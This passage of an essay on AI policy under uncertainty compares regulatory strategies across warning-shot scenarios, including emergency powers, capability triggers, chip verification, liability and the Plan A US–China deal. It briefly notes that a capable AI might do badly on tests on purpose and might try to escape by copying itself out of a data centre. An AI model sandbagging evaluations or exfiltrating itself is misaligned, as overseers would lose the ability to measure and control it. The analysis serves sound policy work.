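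In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning a race to AGI. They propose making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, which would leave future leaders with more options. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience, and uses four scenarios to explore how the costs of AI accidents would affect the technology's net benefits.

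This approach works well for cheap preparations but gives less guidance about expensive ones, because people have different worst cases in mind. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War and worry about conflict between states, so their strategy does not try to slow AI development. Someone whose worst case is an AI system that nobody can control would see that as a serious omission.

### Writing out what happens next

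The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes weaknesses that a proposal's author can find by writing out how it would succeed. A call for "democratic" development of AGI may turn out to have no content beyond an appealing word. An international agreement may depend on countries ignoring good opportunities to cheat. During drafting, the group noticed that the United States and China, in its own scenario, had agreed to a pause they could not yet verify. It added a crash programme on verification before the pause, and this changed what it thinks governments should do now.

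A proposal can also miss the main problem. Suppose a company's newest AI system makes its research 50 times faster, the company isn't sure the system is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause would probably have little effect on what the company does next. A supporter could reply that the law is meant for a different danger or is only one part of a larger plan. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies, but asks the supporter to find a scenario in which the law does matter. The supporter should then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their usual forecast to reach it.

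Even a long scenario can leave out something important. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, a Lawfare podcast from August 2026, Kokotajlo said he might regret that almost nothing important happens in the project's latest scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because it would make the deal more likely.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises the more basic objection that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. Friedman notes that the scenario's authors see roughly a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. But it is still worth asking whether a plan would work if governments tried it, as long as somebody separately estimates the chance that they will, as the scenario's authors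 have done.

None of this AI work is RDM in the strict sense. The carbon tax study and the Colorado River analysis qualify because they tested policies in many modelled futures and used the results to improve those policies. Like RDM, RAND's exercises and strategy papers treat forecasts as unreliable, but they don't test competing policies across a large set of futures. Scenario scrutiny looks for weak points, as RDM does, but usually examines one plan in one future. The AI Futures Project warns against relying too much on a single scenario, so it writes several with different starting conditions.

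### Can anyone trust the results?

People can manipulate these methods through their choice of futures. An opponent of binding rules can add a future in which AI is harmless and the rules are very expensive, and a supporter can leave it out. The usual remedy is to let each side propose the futures it worries about and test every policy against all of them. Robalino and Lempert also made it harder to choose futures that favour one policy by having an algorithm search for a varied set. Someone still has to set the limits of the search, but others can see and change them.

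The lack of a trusted model is a bigger problem for AI policy. Robalino and Lempert could reject any future that did not fit 50 years of economic data. We have no similar record of how legislatures respond to AI accidents, and the 11 crises from other fields are too few and too different to serve as one. A large computer model of AI politics would therefore consist mostly of guesses, and running it thousands of times could make those guesses look better supported than they are.

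Supporters of RDM reply that a model can be useful without being a good predictor. The calculation with 27 combinations uses only invented numbers, but it shows that the shelf-ready bill depends on a clear warning being fairly likely and on Congress leaving the text mostly intact. Anyone who disagrees can change the assumptions and see how the result changes. *A robust decision-making approach in climate policy design for possible net zero futures*, which examines Britain's Sixth Carbon Budget, argues that even conventional energy models often hide how uncertain their results are. For AI, a short calculation that everyone can follow is probably better than a large one that few can check.

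A weakness of minimising the largest regret is that one absurd scenario can decide the result. If someone imagines a future in which binding rules do 50 points of damage, a policymaker using this method would reject the rules, however unlikely that future is. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has used the method for economic decisions but warns that it may not be suitable for planning the electricity network.

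Giving less weight to extreme scenarios doesn't help much, as a companion paper from NESO explains. In the harmless future, binding rules do 6 points of damage. If we count that regret at 90 per cent, it is 5.4 and binding rules still lose. At 80 per cent it is 4.8 and they win. Below about 67 per cent it is smaller than their regret after a clear warning, so the harmless future no longer affects the choice. NESO instead proposes robust Bayesian analysis, which calculates expected values for a range of plausible probabilities, much like the break-even odds above. An unlikely future then has a small influence on the choice, rather than deciding it or having no effect.

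Adding a policy that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose a fourth policy removes 9 points of risk after a weak warning and none after a clear one, but adds 10 points when no warning comes. Its largest regret is 15, so nobody who minimises regret would choose it. But it raises the best possible result after a weak warning from 6 points to 9, which increases the regret of binding rules in that scenario from 3 to 6. The reporting law, whose largest regret is still 5, is now the policy that minimises regret. Analysts should therefore remove options that nobody wants before they calculate regret, and be suspicious of any choice that depends on one.

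Robust methods can lead analysts to choose a weak policy if they only compare policies with one another, because even the best option may do little. Some people worry that these methods favour bland policies that do a little good everywhere, though in the example minimising regret favoured binding rules, the strictest of the three original policies. On the original odds, the total risk was 19 per cent without any new policy, and each of the three would leave it above 15 per cent. An analyst who also sets an absolute target, such as a risk below 5 per cent in every scenario, will find that all three fail and that somebody needs to propose a stronger policy.

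## Which AI policies help in which scenarios

The table below lists judgements of how well nine kinds of AI policy work in the three warning scenarios and in a fourth future, where AI proves less dangerous than people feared. The judgements assume that each policy is already in force (or, for the shelf-ready bill, already drafted), so they leave out its chance of passing. E marks a judgement supported by a real case, usually from another field, and A marks one that rests on argument alone.

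| Policy | Clear warning shot | Weak warning shot | No warning | AI less dangerous than feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Adds detail about a cause that people already accept (A) | Can settle what caused the accident, as OpenAI's admission did (E) | May expose a hidden danger, but officials can overlook it, as before Three Mile Island (E) | Costs little and helps with ordinary accidents (A) |
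| Shelf-ready bill | Shapes the law that passes, as in 1962 (E) | May still fail, as background checks did after Sandy Hook (E) | Stays in a drawer (A) | Costs little, unless a false alarm gets it passed (A) |
| Standing emergency powers | Let officials act before legislators do, as after Three Mile Island (E) | Help only if officials may act while the cause is in dispute (A) | Go unused until too late (A) | Tempt governments to punish companies they dislike, as in the 2026 Anthropic dispute (E) |
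| If-then rules | Take effect without a new vote (A) | Work if the trigger doesn't depend on what people think the accident meant (A) | Work only if the trigger measures what AI can do, and the AI can't hide it (A) | Cost little if nothing meets the trigger (A) |
| Chip tracking and verification | Let governments enforce a halt much sooner (A) | Support narrower limits, such as export controls (A) | Do little unless a rule already relies on them (A) | Waste some money and may threaten privacy (A) |
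| Binding safety and security rules | Do early what legislators would probably do later (A) | Protect people while legislators argue (A) | Give the main domestic protection, if they address the right danger (A) | Can cost far more than expected, as part of Sarbanes-Oxley did (E) |
| Liability | Makes companies pay if they leave a known fault in place (A) | Lets a court decide the cause, perhaps years later (A) | Deters weakly, because nobody could collect after a catastrophe (A) | Compensates victims of ordinary accidents (A) |
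| Pandemic and cyber defence | Limits the damage from a repeat (A) | Helps whatever caused the attack (A) | Helps against misuse but hardly at all against a takeover (A) | Still helps against criminals and epidemics, which did great harm without AI in 2020 and 2021 (E) |
| US–China agreement to slow AI | Gives both countries time to find the fault (A) | Could break down over the cause, a dispute that hampered cooperation on COVID-19 (E) | Gives hidden faults more time to surface (A) | Delays useful technology by years (A) |

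Only nine of the 36 judgements are supported by a real case, and just one of those nine is in the no-warning column. Binding rules matter most in that column, so nobody has been able to test the main argument for them.

### Measures for almost any future

In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking even if AI develops slowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists the options that came out of the meeting. Officials could agree on observable signs that AI is becoming more dangerous, learn to test models themselves, rehearse crises and set up secure channels for companies to report problems. They could also create a coordination centre modelled partly on the one for counterterrorism. Ted Lieu, who took part in the meeting,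 introduced the AI Kill Switch Act ten months later.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply five tests to each policy. It must target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it must hardly slow the spread of existing AI. It must have little downside or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research. It must not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

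Whether a measure deserves either label depends on which futures people consider. For example, Fist and colleagues include tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They think these controls, combined with other steps, could lengthen the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years, which would give the United States leverage in negotiations. But Friedman thinks Beijing would see a deal as containment if it preserved a decisive American lead. Someone who hopes for an agreement might therefore come to regret the controls.

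Disclosure passes the five tests more easily. Two bills in Congress would extend it to models that companies use only internally. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would also require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research. Officials would learn of one important danger sign before anything went wrong.

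People disagree about how much AI companies should publish. Fist and colleagues want disclosure laws to cover risk management, incidents and the values that companies train their models to follow, but would let companies choose whether to publish scientific results. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research made public. This would let outsiders check what companies are doing. It would also help rivals catch up, which the group considers an advantage because it spreads power. Anyone who worries more about terrorists or hostile states than about powerful companies will probably see helping rivals as a drawback.

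### Emergency powers and triggers

A bill drafted in advance and a standing emergency power both prepare a government for an accident, but only the emergency power lets officials stop an AI system the same day. For the power to be useful after a weak warning, officials must be able to meet its standard of proof while people still dispute the cause. If orders lasted only a few days, reasonable suspicion could be enough, because a mistaken order would do the company little harm.

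Fist and colleagues want CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, to set risk thresholds for AI that automates AI research. If a model passed a threshold, officials would consider how to move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work into safety, defence and wider use of existing AI. This trigger is weaker than a true if-then rule because officials could consider such a move and still do nothing.

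Somebody also has to measure whether a model has passed the threshold. The company knows its models best, but it would bear the cost of the stricter rule. An auditor that the company pays will want repeat business. A government centre is more independent but needs access and staff. Fist and colleagues call $84 million a year the minimum budget for CAISI, and propose placing some of its staff inside the companies. The law could also remove the incentive to delay testing by applying the stricter rule unless an outside tester confirms that the model is below the threshold.

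Legislators can easily set a trigger too late. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. If outside testing takes ten months to set up, abilities will have quadrupled by the time it starts, so legislators have to set the trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the danger begins at half the level they assumed, testing will start five months too late. But a very early trigger will often apply to harmless models, so legislators could use early triggers for less disruptive measures, such as extra tests, and later ones for shutdowns.

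Companies can also game a trigger by dividing a task between several smaller models, or by training a model to do badly on a test they know is coming. Tests of ability matter most in the no-warning scenario, but they are also least reliable there, because a capable AI system might do badly on purpose.

Physical measures are harder to fake. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo suggests limiting how companies divide their computing power, with perhaps 80 per cent reserved for serving customers and 20 per cent for research. Inspectors might eventually be able to check this partly from a data centre's electricity use. But the split measures how much research a company does, and inspectors could learn very little from it about how dangerous that research is.

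A law could use both kinds of trigger and act on whichever goes off first. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system and a 10 per cent chance of going off for a harmless one. If their errors are independent, using both would reduce the chance of missing a dangerous system from 30 to 9 per cent, but raise the chance of a false alarm for a harmless one from 10 to 19 per cent.

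### Building the ability to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks governments should have the ability to stop AI development even before they agree that they want to use it. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world halt frontier AI on demand. The kill switch in Lieu's bill would instead stop individual systems.

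Part of MIRI's argument is that a frightening accident can change politicians' minds within weeks, but finding the world's AI chips and installing monitoring equipment would take years. MIRI also thinks that people who disagree about whether to halt AI development should be able to agree that humanity ought to have the option. It adds that the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

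MIRI itself wants an eventual halt, which it says might last decades, so a sceptic could reasonably expect governments to use the switch once they had it, rather than keep it as an option. The system would also give governments a lot of control over who may build AI. Even under its own plan, MIRI rates the risk of a bad permanent political order as medium, though it rates the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI is meant to limit the burden on everyone else. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications.

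Whether this is feasible depends on whether each country can verify what others do with their chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, with a serious effort, governments could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. Under one scheme, data centres would contain special-purpose monitoring hardware, and both sides would build another data centre that they trust to analyse confidential information without revealing it.

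According to Fist and colleagues, no verification technology is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on verification. They suggest a contest in which teams receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated.

The history of nuclear testing gives MIRI's argument some support. Verification work can make an agreement possible, and gaps in that work can limit what the agreement covers. The Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela, a programme for detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the treaty left out underground tests, largely because governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

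A system based on chips may also stop working eventually. As training requires less computing power, people may be able to train a dangerous model on a few scattered machines, which would be much harder to find than a data centre the size of a town. The system is therefore most useful if the political will to halt emerges fairly soon after governments have built it.

### Binding rules, liability and defence

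People who want binding rules now have to answer the objection that such rules would give China the lead. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Fist and colleagues worry that rules without an international agreement would put American companies at a disadvantage. But they also cite an industry estimate that the American lead would grow by about seven months if Chinese companies could no longer train their models on the outputs of American ones. If that is roughly right, Chinese companies depend a good deal on American models, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. But the estimate may be too high, because the industry wants protection from this kind of copying.

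Security rules are useful in more futures than most other binding rules are. If a rival can steal a company's best model, the company can't use its lead to work on safety. The same protections can make it harder for an AI system to escape. In Plan A, for instance, data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. If AI turns out to be fairly harmless, good security still protects trade secrets. An advocate who can get only one binding rule passed could reasonably choose a security rule.

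Liability lets victims sue after an accident, which gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. One of the design factors in *Mapping AI Policy* is to make the "least-cost avoider" responsible, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That is probably the developer if a model has a hidden fault, but it may be the hospital if a hospital lets an AI system run its network without a backup.

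This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the company behind it is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $95 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

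Liability can also make companies keep quiet about accidents. Legislators could reduce this problem by waiving fines for companies that report promptly, while leaving victims free to sue.

Defences such as disease monitoring and secure software work even if people don't agree about AI. In the better of Jackson's four scenarios, resilience protects profits. In the worse ones, where failures spread through supply chains and infrastructure, a company or even a country might need it to survive. A country that gets advanced AI later but handles accidents better could end up ahead. The scenarios are illustrations, and Jackson deliberately leaves out extreme abundance and extinction, so we can't use them to judge whether resilience would help against an AI takeover.

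Defence is also harder in some fields than others. AI can find and fix weaknesses in software almost as readily as it can exploit them. Fist and colleagues think AI helps attackers more in biology, because attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and better ventilation. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and spending $80 million a year on early detection of new pathogens. MIRI shares this worry and doubts that a defensive strategy would be enough.

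### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed proposal for a US–China agreement. Kokotajlo sums it up in four principles: slow AI research to a normal pace, make the research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the deal reversible. If the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the renewed race would be much faster, so under the last principle governments would destroy the data centres built during the deal.

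In the scenario, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes how they take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 per cent.

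AI then improves under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Companies guard these systems heavily and use them to work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Life still changes very quickly. Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend supports everyone else.

The plan's authors expect the deal to weaken with time, so the plan doesn't hold AI back for longer. Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was fully in force for barely two years. But the authors would let the pause continue if alignment remained unsolved.

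Plan A depends on strong political will. Alexander says the story assumes a wise American government but has China behave believably. In the story, several alarming incidents convince American leaders that they are losing control, so the plan also needs clear warning shots. The authors consider the plan unlikely to happen, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

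Friedman mainly doubts the bargain itself, which would give China access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Inspectors' ability to detect cheating wouldn't make the deal attractive to a government that thinks it is losing by it. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain would also want something in return. Friedman adds that the project's own assessment lists essential verification work that is behind schedule or that nobody has started.

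Making data centres easy to destroy might also tempt one side to attack first after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side could still strike back after an attack, a protection that a vulnerable data centre does not offer. It is also much harder to tell whether a rival has started a dangerous AI project than whether it has launched a missile.

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many other responses. Soares doubts the plan would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, says even a partial or badly executed version would help, because verification and openness provide much of the benefit. Mowshowitz takes the threat seriously but accepts that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose the plan, because in that case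 it would have enormous drawbacks and lose its main benefit.

The AI Futures Project and Friedman disagree much less about what to do next. The project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* recommends that the government learn more about what is happening in AI and prepare to coordinate with adversaries. Friedman prefers a gradual approach over a grand bargain, starting with crisis hotlines, notifications and limited inspections, and also considers verification research and stronger domestic regulators sensible investments. An advocate can therefore support these first steps without deciding whether Plan A is realistic.

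### Policies that need each other

A bill drafted in advance is much less useful if nobody learns what caused an accident. Suppose investigators have a 30 per cent chance of tracing a serious accident to AI and, if they do, Congress has a 20 per cent chance of passing a good law. The overall chance of a good law is then 6 per cent. A reporting duty that doubles the chance of tracing the accident raises this to 12 per cent, and so does a prepared bill that doubles the chance of Congress acting well. Both policies together raise it to 24 per cent, a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with 6 for either alone.

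Verification and a treaty depend on each other even more. Without verification, a treaty requires each government to trust a rival that has strong reasons to cheat. Without a treaty, verification could still help enforce export controls or a domestic limit on training, but these uses would hardly justify its full cost. The case for building verification first is that it may make a treaty more likely. Suppose a verified treaty would remove 10 points of catastrophe risk and an unverified one only 1 point. If working verification raises the chance of a treaty from 5 to 10 per cent, it removes an expected 0.95 points of risk (0.1 × 10 − 0.05 × 1). If the chance stays at 5 per cent, it removes 0.45.

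Other policies partly replace each other. When companies already have to meet strict safety rules, an if-then rule adds less, and so does the threat of a lawsuit. An advocate who has won one of these policies should probably work next on making it effective, for example by securing staff for the regulator, before seeking another policy with the same purpose.

### Concentrating or spreading effort

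Whether to prepare for one scenario or several depends partly on how quickly extra work becomes less useful. Suppose the first person on a project adds 4 units of value, the second 2, the third 1 and the fourth a half. Four people add 12 units if they split evenly between two such projects, but only 7.5 if they all join one. But some projects achieve nothing below a certain size. If a campaign for binding rules needs all four people to win a vote worth 15 units, they should all work on it.

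Most individuals should specialise, even if the field as a whole should spread its effort. An engineer who is five times as productive at building verification hardware as at drafting bills should build hardware, unless an hour of equally good work on bills is worth more than five times as much. Kokotajlo similarly advises people who understand hardware to develop monitoring devices, and policy specialists to pursue smaller steps such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

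A person's position matters as well as their skills. Fist and colleagues recommend that AI companies publish more about automated research. This needs no vote in Congress, and employees can press their managers to do it. A legislator's aide can find sponsors for a bill. An organisation famous for demanding a halt may struggle to convince sceptics that its analysis of an accident is neutral, so a different group might be better suited to that work.

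The danger is that everyone specialises in the same scenario. After the Hugging Face break-in, it was natural to prepare for another incident of that kind, and few people get credit for planning for a catastrophe that comes without warning. Funders are best placed to notice such gaps because they can see what many groups are doing. Ten more people would enlarge the field of verification by about a fifth, while ten more lobbyists would probably make little difference to the AI bills already before Congress.
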